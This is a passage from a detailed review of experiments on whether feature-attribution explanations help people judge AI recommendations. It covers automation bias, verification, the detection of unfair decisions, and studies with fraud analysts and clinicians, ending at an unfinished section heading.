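| Chest X-rays | 72.4% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Loans | about 80% | about 82% | 38.0% | 37.5% |

With attributions, factory workers got better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Radiologists accepted more correct and more wrong recommendations, like the overseer in the example of a hundred cases, and their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right. The share of wrong recommendations they rejected fell from 57.7% to 50.8%. This drop could be chance, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five errors in each set of images, so each participant had few chances to catch one. Even so, these figures provide no evidence that attributions help radiologists catch more of the AI's errors.

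*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) also gave a partly favourable result. It reanalysed data from 146 people who had judged loan applications and 96 who had judged job applicants. Some had seen "local" explanations, SHAP-style attributions for the case at hand, and others had seen "model-centric" ones, meant to convey how the model works in general. When the recommendation was right, people with local explanations decided correctly more often. When the AI expressed low confidence, their estimated accuracy from the fitted statistical model was 59%, against 49% for people with model-centric explanations. When it expressed high confidence, the estimates were 81% and 73%. The AI's stated confidence made a much larger difference than the kind of explanation.

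When the recommendation was wrong and the AI expressed low confidence, the effect depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a personality trait called need for cognition. Among people low in this trait, those who saw attributions accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw model-centric explanations, but among people high in it, those who saw attributions accepted more. This result comes from 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant.

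The reanalysis included no group that saw only the predictions, so the attributions may have been better than the alternative but no better than giving no explanation. The contrast between local and general explanations is also unclear, because the loan study compared attributions with anchor rules, which explain individual predictions too.

### Can the user verify the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that the results are mixed because an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI classifies a maze as solvable and draws a path through it. Solving the maze might take several minutes, but checking that the path crosses no walls takes a few seconds. Similarly, if an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer without knowing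 how the AI found it. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning.

A feature attribution describes how the model reached its answer, but it is usually a poor way to verify that answer. On the bar chart for the loan applicant with a predicted 31% risk of default, the longest bars were for having no credit history and only four months in the current job. The officer can confirm that the bars add up and check the form against a letter from the employer, but neither check shows that the risk is 31%.

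Suppose that applicants like this one who have just left a permanent job for a better-paid one actually default 15% of the time. The bank's form doesn't record why people changed jobs, so the model predicts a 31% risk for all of them, with the same bars as for people who lost their previous job. The bar for short employment may usefully prompt the officer to ask about the job change. But to find out whether the risk is below the bank's limit of 25%, the officer would need to know how often earlier applicants in that position had repaid, which the chart doesn't show.

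Even a perfect risk score would leave each outcome uncertain. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical details, one who repays and one who defaults. The model would give both the same recommendation and attribution, so a user could not tell them apart from the chart. If the 31% default risk is exactly right, 69 out of 100 such applicants would repay. A researcher who graded decisions by outcomes would count the recommendation to refuse as wrong in those 69 cases, although refusing all 100 would follow the bank's policy.

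For this reason, Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people defer to the machine when it is more likely than they are to be right, which they call strategy-graded reliance. This is a fairer way to judge a single decision. But when two groups in an experiment see the same cases, bad luck affects both equally, so a difference between them can still show the effect of an explanation.

Fok and Weld accept that an attribution can sometimes expose an obvious flaw, such as a system diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think this is rare because models often make mistakes for believable reasons. For example, penalizing someone for having spent only four months in a job looks sensible even when it is unjustified in that person's case. A model can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who rejects a correct answer because the explanation looks odd introduces an error.

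To support their account, they list 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In all five tasks where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, recommendations and confidence scores without explanations achieved it too. None of the first five tasks used a standard feature attribution. Four used written rationales for answers to questions, two of them interactive, and the fifth highlighted a path through a maze.

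The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. They also set a demanding standard for success. They would count an explanation as a failure if it helped someone catch more of a machine's errors but left that person less accurate than the machine.

The circuit-board experiment was published after their paper and fits it well. A heatmap that marks one corner of a board shows the worker where to look, and the worker can easily spot a missing component by comparing that corner with the picture of a faultless board. A heatmap can also show a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist may still have to judge whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

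### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, and that overreliance often results from this choice. In many earlier experiments, they say, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help. For example, someone answering a question about a passage may find it as much work to assess the AI's written argument as to read the passage. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

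In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of different sizes. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance when the mazes were large (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference when they were small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25). Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the paths to help on medium mazes too, so the results only partly support their account.

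They then varied how hard the explanation was to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as a highlighted path, but people have to trace them square by square. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighting, and written directions did not reduce it compared with giving no explanation. When the researchers made errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

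In an experiment with 114 people and large mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This is a reason for caution about experiments that offer little reward for accuracy, such as the loan study by Jakubik and colleagues, where a correct decision earned a bonus of four cents. A loan officer has more at stake, but may also have a long queue of applications and a manager who counts how many are finished each day.

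These experiments show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but the maze is an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Anyone who made the effort would find the error. Better pay might persuade a loan officer to study an attribution for longer, but it wouldn't supply the missing repayment records. Making it easier to get evidence from outside the chart would help, for example by giving the officer a quick way to confirm a job change with the employer.

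The results on need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking hard, also suggest that effort is not the only obstacle. Cau and Spano found that when the AI was wrong and unsure, people who enjoy thinking hard did worse with attributions. If effort were the only obstacle, these people should have benefited most, or at least not been harmed. Cau and Spano suggest that they engaged more deeply with the explanation and persuaded themselves that the AI was right. The evidence is thin, but it fits what one would expect if an attribution offers plausible reasons without a way to test them.

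### What the user already believes

People may sense that an answer is wrong even when they can't verify it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examined how such intuitions affect the use of explanations. The 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either judged whether people earned more than $50,000 or guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with an AI's prediction and an explanation, and thought aloud while deciding. The AI's predictions were correct in 10 of the 16 cases.

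The explanation was a LIME attribution for half of the cases. For the others, it was two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| | Income: LIME | Income: similar cases | Profession: LIME | Profession: similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 60.6% | 71.1% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 42.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 75.0% |
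| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 70.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 58.3% |

People working alone had been right 61.1% of the time about income and 60.0% about professions, and LIME did not significantly improve on this. When shown similar cases, they did better than they had alone and better than the AI alone (62.5%). LIME made people more willing to take the AI's advice, which helped when the advice was right but led to many more mistakes when it was wrong. No group saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may have caused some of this. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is sounder, although each percentage in the lower two rows comes from no more than about 25 decisions.

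The researchers used participants' comments to identify three ways people came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong view of the answer. For example, one participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that suggested otherwise. Some disagreed with how the explanation treated a particular feature. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

People with weak intuitions tended to search the explanation for something wrong and to defer to the AI if they found nothing. On the income task, participants who saw LIME explanations switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of those cases they said they had little idea of the answer, and in the other three they agreed with the attribution. On the profession task this happened ten times, and in four of those participants followed the AI even though they disagreed with the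 explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

This account explains why the same attribution can help one person and mislead another. It also fits the earlier experiment, in which people agreed with the model more often when they couldn't see what the features were. But overseers don't necessarily need long experience. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for factory workers. The picture of a faultless board presumably gave novices most of the knowledge they needed.

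Similar cases may have worked for a related reason. They showed people what had happened to comparable individuals and whether the AI had been right about them, and an attribution contains neither fact. When the AI was wrong, participants whose first answer was right kept it 13 times out of 15 if the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 7 times out of 13 if it had been right about both. Two cases cannot prove a recommendation right or wrong, so this success fits poorly with a strict version of the verification account, although Fok and Weld allow that explanations can make verification easier without making it complete.

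A bank could do something similar by showing its officers two earlier applicants who had also just changed jobs, with the model's scores and whether they repaid. But the bank would have repayment records only for people it had approved, so the most useful examples would be scarce for the kinds of applicant the model usually recommends refusing.

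## Experiments on whether attributions help users notice unfair decisions

An explanation might help an overseer reject an unfair recommendation, for example by showing Herbert that the hiring system counted April's race against her. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) point out that researchers and companies often promise this benefit, but there was little evidence for it.

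An attribution can show race or gender directly only if the model has it as an input. Many models instead have a proxy feature, an input correlated with a protected trait. For example, if an application lists a women's college, a model can usually infer the applicant's gender even when gender isn't an input.

In some experiments, participants say how fair a system seems. Other experiments measure disparities in the final decisions, such as the difference between the share of women and the share of men who are wrongly turned down.

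### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 lay people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruitment software makes similar guesses when it searches for candidates online. Participants saw a model's recommendation for each biography. The researchers chose cases in which every error the model made matched the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women.

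| Person | Actual occupation | Recommendation | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor | 3 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | 1 |

One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw LIME highlights from a model that used task-relevant words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third saw highlights from a model that used words predictive of gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The two models made the same recommendation for all 14 people, so they were equally biased.

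Highlighting made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 59.5% without it, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. But it did affect how often people overrode the model. According to Gallaga's University of Texas article *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw task-relevant words highlighted. The table shows how each kind of highlighting changed overrides compared with no highlighting. The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if highlighting had no effect.

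| | Gendered words | Task-relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Women: wrong recommendations overridden | Slightly more (*p* = 0.083) | No change |
| Women: right recommendations overridden | Slightly more (*p* = 0.110) | More (*p* = 0.013) |
| Men: wrong recommendations overridden | No change | Fewer (*p* = 0.011) |
| Men: right recommendations overridden | Slightly more (*p* = 0.078) | Slightly fewer |

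Several of these differences could be due to chance, but neither kind of highlighting made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted became more willing to call a woman a professor, whether or not she was one.

This still changed the measured disparity. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 9.7 points, both because participants made this mistake less often about women and because they made it more often about men. Highlighting task-relevant words widened the gap.

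A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of better oversight. Someone who decided each biography by tossing a coin would, on average, have had no gap. Indiscriminate overriding also looked harmless in this mix of cases, because the model was wrong about three of the six women it called teachers.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the model's fairness at 3.53 when explanations showed task-relevant words and 2.54 when they showed gendered words, although the recommendations were identical. Participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest, but they were no better at choosing which to override. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that people react to whether an explanation shows a sensitive feature, which is an unreliable sign of whether outcomes are unfair.

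### Removing the feature but not the disparity

A small example shows why the sign is unreliable. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and all would repay. Twenty of the women went to women's colleges. The bank's model starts everyone at 100 points, makes the deductions below and rejects anyone left with fewer than 75.

| | Model with gender | Model without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for being a woman | 10 | – |
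| Deduction for a women's college | 20 | 30 |
| Score of a woman from a women's college | 70 | 70 |
| Score of any other woman | 90 | 100 |
| Score of a man | 100 | 100 |
| Women refused | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Men refused | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

After a complaint, the bank removes gender from the model's inputs and retrains it. The new model deducts more for the college and refuses the same 20 women, so the gap is still 20 points. But their charts no longer show a bar for gender, so a loan officer who checks for that bar will find nothing wrong.

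The bank could also close the gap while leaving gender visible. If the second model gave every woman 10 extra points, those from women's colleges would score 80 and get their loans. Gender would then affect every woman's score, and many people would call the model unfair. To find the disparity, someone has to count refusals by gender across many applicants and know which of them would have repaid.

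### Gender on the chart, or only a college

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice when a model uses a proxy for gender. They took real records of small online loans and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of men but only 40% of women had repaid on time. One kind of model used gender directly, and the other used the borrower's university, which could act as a proxy because the list of universities included women's colleges.

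Each of 350 online participants predicted whether ten applicants would repay on time. In every set of ten, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. Adding the chart had these effects:

| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, out of 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
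| Women predicted to repay | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men predicted to repay | −4 points (not significant) | No change |

The chart helped people recognise bias when it included gender, but not when it included only the applicant's university. In both cases, it made their decisions less favourable to women. Some participants interpreted the university's bar as information about the university's quality. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

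Accuracy rose by four points when the chart showed gender and by two when it showed university. It rose because women had repaid less often in the invented data, so going along with the bias led to more correct decisions. This difference in repayment also means that the lower acceptance of women is a different kind of disparity from the one in the professor experiment, which compared error rates. But when the chart showed gender, participants' rejection rate for people who would have repaid rose by about seven points.

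The finding about gender seems to contradict Schoeffer and colleagues, whose participants treated women more favourably when gendered words were highlighted. One possible reason is that those participants saw only gendered words highlighted, so the highlights gave them no legitimate reason to accept the recommendation. A loan chart also lists the size of the loan, the applicant's job and other ordinary features. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study accepted the prediction that a woman would pay late, reasoning that the negative bars other than gender still supported it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but real charts usually mix sensitive and ordinary features, as the loan charts did.

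After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some of those in the university condition which colleges were linked to women. The share of women predicted to repay then rose by ten points among participants who had charts and were told both facts. Participants who were told both facts but had no charts rated the model as less fair than before, but their decisions did not change significantly. One reason may be that they still couldn't see how much the college had counted in each case.

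Giving people both charts and warnings did not lead to fairer decisions than giving them neither. The warnings mostly undid the harm that the charts had done. The estimate of the warnings' effect is also less reliable, because it compares each person's first ten decisions with their second ten. Everyone answered questions about fairness in between, and no group continued without a warning.

### What makes a single prediction look unfair

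*Explaining Models* (2019) examined whether some styles of explanation reveal unfairness better than others. Dodge, Liao and colleagues showed 160 online workers predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Half of the workers saw predictions from a model that was trained on the original COMPAS records and counted being African American against a defendant. The rest saw predictions from a model trained on records that the researchers had altered to remove most of this effect.

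Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions. Two of the six were for defendants so close to the dividing line that, in the original model, changing their recorded race would have changed the prediction. The workers saw one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Input influence:** plus and minus signs showing how strongly the model weighs each feature. This is the closest to an attribution, but the signs were the same for every defendant.
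- **Demographic:** the percentage of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome.
- **Sensitivity:** the changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.
- **Case-based:** the outcomes of the most similar past defendants.

On average, workers rated the altered model as fairer and gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Ratings for race-dependent predictions fell more with the sensitivity and case-based explanations, which concern the particular defendant, than with the other two. People are unlikely to overlook a statement that a man would have got the opposite prediction if he had been white.

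However, a third of the workers thought that using race was fair or had no view either way, and they did not rate the original model as less fair. Showing that a model uses race therefore matters only to overseers who already object to it. Dodge and colleagues collected only ratings, so the results do not show whether anyone would have overruled an unfair prediction. A sensitivity explanation also can't expose a proxy this way. In the example of the women's college, gender is not an input to the second model, so the explanation could show only that a different college would have led to a loan.

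### Patterns across many decisions

People who see many recommendations might notice a pattern that no single explanation shows. In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), each of 294 participants chose between two job candidates 60 times: 20 times alone, 20 times with an AI's recommendation and 20 times alone again. In each round, 14 of the 20 pairs consisted of a man and a woman. The AI recommended the man in all 14 of these pairs for some participants and the woman in all 14 for the others.

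Some participants also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that the AI would have chosen the other candidate if her education score had been higher. Gender appeared only in the photographs, and the explanations never mentioned it. The AI's real rule was to pick one gender, but the researchers had matched the pairs so that the favoured candidate was better in at least one respect, so there was always another plausible reason for the choice.

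Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates had similar qualifications. Only eight of the 294 reported noticing the gender bias. More may have noticed, since the question was open-ended and optional, but eight is very few for a bias that followed a rule with no exceptions.

The bias also affected the final round, after the AI was removed. People who had seen no explanations favoured the same gender as the AI had, and people who had seen explanations favoured the other. Favouring the other gender is no fairer, and hardly anyone seems to have done it knowingly, so the second result isn't a success for explanations. It also conflicts with an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing. According to Goyal and colleagues, explanations in that experiment made people's decisions less fair, even after the predictions and explanations were removed. Kuhl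 and Bush did not test attributions, so their experiment is mainly evidence of how easily people miss a pattern when each case comes with a reasonable explanation.

The largest experiment tested professionals and left them much less to discover. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

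A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" one that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Both AIs showed plus and minus signs for each characteristic, based on LIME, so users of the generic AI could see a man get two pluses for gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers also told these users that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

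Participants given the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Overseers can therefore ignore much of a biased system's advice and still produce biased results, if the advice they do take favours one group.

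Every AI in the study came with signs, so the experiment can't show whether the signs reduced or increased discrimination compared with recommendations alone. It does show that displaying gender, even with a warning, was not enough to prevent discrimination. Part of the reason may be that most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. In later interviews, professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

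## Studies with fraud analysts and clinicians

Professional reviewers know things that most experimental participants don't. A fraud analyst knows what purchases on a stolen card usually look like and can compare the delivery address with the cardholder's history. A doctor has the patient's symptoms and test results as well as the model's output. This knowledge could make attributions more useful, because experts are more likely to notice when a feature counts in the wrong direction, but it could also make them redundant, because experts already know what to check. Professionals also work under time pressure, and their mistakes cost money or harm patients, so a realistic test has to measure more than the share of correct answers.

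### Three analysts at an online retailer

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and analysts accept or decline the payments with inconclusive scores.

The analysts reviewed 200 payments without the model, then 200 with its score, then 900 with the score and an attribution chart. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each chart listed the six most influential of the model's 111 features, in red if they raised the risk score and in green if they lowered it.

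Half of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time without the model but only 51.0% with its score. With attributions from one of three methods, their accuracy was between 56.5% (TreeInterpreter) and 59.7% (SHAP). None of these gains over the score alone was statistically significant. All three were also measured against the same 200 score-only payments, so if the analysts happened to do badly on those, every attribution method would have looked helpful.

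Analysts took 45 seconds on average to decide with the score, down from 60, and attributions made no significant difference to their speed. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide quickly. Jesus and colleagues suspect this is because LIME's charts varied too little, since one feature appeared in 90% of them.

### The same analysts under working conditions

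In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen before. This time, as in the analysts' normal work, 15% of the payments were fraudulent and analysts could escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments. Of the two placebo explanations, one listed features chosen at random and the other listed irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

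Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main measure, because it treats a missed $1,000 fraud and a blocked $10 sale as equally bad. Their alternative, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, it is:

regret = (3 × value of accepted frauds + 0.8 × value of declined legitimate payments) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

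A legitimate payment is worth four times its amount to the retailer, because the customer is expected to spend another three times that amount in future. Declining it costs 0.8 times its amount, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Accepting a fraudulent payment costs three times its amount, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

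Suppose there are 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. An analyst who accepts everything is right 85% of the time and loses 13% of the possible revenue. An analyst who catches half of the frauds but declines 12% of the legitimate payments is right 82% of the time but loses 9%. The real analysts' results with the score were very close to the second analyst's.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Regret | Average time |
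|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The times include ten minutes for each escalated payment. The score made analysts faster mainly because they escalated fewer payments (2.2%, down from 5.9%), which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The score also made them more accurate but did not significantly reduce regret.

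Attributions did not significantly change accuracy or regret, but analysts were significantly slower with SHAP or TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. They caught fewer frauds with every attribution method, but this could be chance, because each condition had only about 75 frauds. They also caught fewer with the placebos, so the content of the attributions is unlikely to be the cause.

Analysts could tell real explanations from placebos. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With placebos, they reported about the same confidence as with the score alone. But they escalated no fewer payments when they had attributions, so the extra confidence doesn't seem to have changed what they did.

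Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from attributions in the first experiment as statistically significant, although Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment but raised it in the second. The different share of frauds doesn't fully explain this. If the analysts in the first experiment had made errors at the same rates on a sample with 15% fraud, the score would still have lowered their accuracy, from about 77% to 72%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse when half the payments are fraudulent. The smaller samples in the first experiment are another possible reason.

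The second experiment is more realistic, but it involved only three people, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. By the time they saw the placebos, they may have learned to ignore the charts, in which case the experiment would overstate how much faster people decide with placebos. They also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they would get at work, so the experiment can't show whether feedback would have taught them to use attributions better.

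In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that ignoring explanations that made no sense let them get through payments faster. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily verify against other data and information about how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments, neither of which an attribution provides.

### Eight versions of the same chart

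Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested a larger group, though only five of their 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Many of the others knew machine learning well. The group made 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets: one on card fraud, two on credit, one on income and one on health risks in pregnancy.

For each case, participants saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then marked the case as a risk or not. The charts came from eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent features.

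The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and higher is better for accuracy and clarity. The first two columns compare each version against having no explanation, and the last compares it against the average explanation.

| What replaced absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the possible range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
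| Values from past cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Past values, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar past cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Past cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the versions significantly changed accuracy, but several raised confidence. If people without explanations reported high confidence in half of their decisions, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%.

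However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the conditional version, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from about 68% to 81% of the time with one. The study doesn't rule out a useful gain or a serious loss. It also included only five professionals, too few to show whether professionals use attributions differently from other people.

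Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. But higher confidence alone is not evidence of overreliance, because people can feel more confident while making the same decisions. Unjustified confidence could still do harm by making reviewers less likely to ask for a second opinion, although the retailer's analysts kept escalating payments at about the same rate.

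All three fraud studies include authors from Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their results are hardly favorable to explanations, so commercial interest is not an obvious source of bias. But the studies also share some authors, and these overlaps make them less independent than work by three separate teams.

### Why proxy metrics are a poor guide

A developer choosing among these eight versions would normally use proxy metrics. One common test removes features from a case in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Another adds them back in the same order. Other metrics measure how concentrated an attribution is on a few features, or how much it changes when the case changes slightly.

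Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted how people responded, controlling for case difficulty and reviewer experience. None of the scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Replacing absent features with zeros gave the best result on the removal test, but participants found those charts the most confusing. The version based on a chosen range of outputs did best on adding features back and on concentrating on a few features, but participants found its charts the second most confusing. Attributions that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

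These metrics can still help an engineer check whether an attribution matches the model, but they are a poor way to choose a chart for a loan officer.

### Deliberately biased diagnoses

Medical studies have often lacked a condition in which participants see the model's prediction without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 experiment by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model and SHAP explanations than unaided.

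*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

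After two cases without a model, each participant saw six cases with a model's predictions. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. In three of the six cases, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

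| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps reduced the loss in clinicians' accuracy by about 2.3 points, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without the model.

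This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to expose a biased model, because the researchers had tried to make the fault easy to see. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the model was "completely focused" on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition, and that the team had expected participants to notice. However, the experiment was an online survey of clinicians who make treatment decisions. Specialists who read X-rays all day might have understood the heatmaps better.

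### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that names features dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and marks where they appear on the skin. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features typical of the disease. This gives a specialist much more to check than a plain attribution does.

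The study had 116 clinicians distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnoses. Adding the explanations raised it to 73.2%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

Confidence and trust changed much more. Adding explanations to the system's diagnoses raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by 17.5%. Because every clinician saw the explained version last, practice may account for some of these increases. Clinicians trusted the system equally whether it reported high or low certainty. With explanations, they also agreed with 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses, up from 63.0% without them, although this increase was not statistically significant.

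*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 follow-up, reported more favourable results. In the study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while researchers tracked their eye movements. Seeing explanations alongside the system's diagnoses significantly raised their balanced accuracy, by 2.8 percentage points over seeing the diagnoses alone. If melanomas and harmless moles were equally common, that would be about one extra correct diagnosis in every 36. However, a bank could not reproduce this kind of explanation by adding a bar chart to a risk score.

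Plain heatmaps helped neurosurgeons less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions and to 88.5% when the researchers added heatmaps, but the second increase was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

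### Trust, good advice and bad advice

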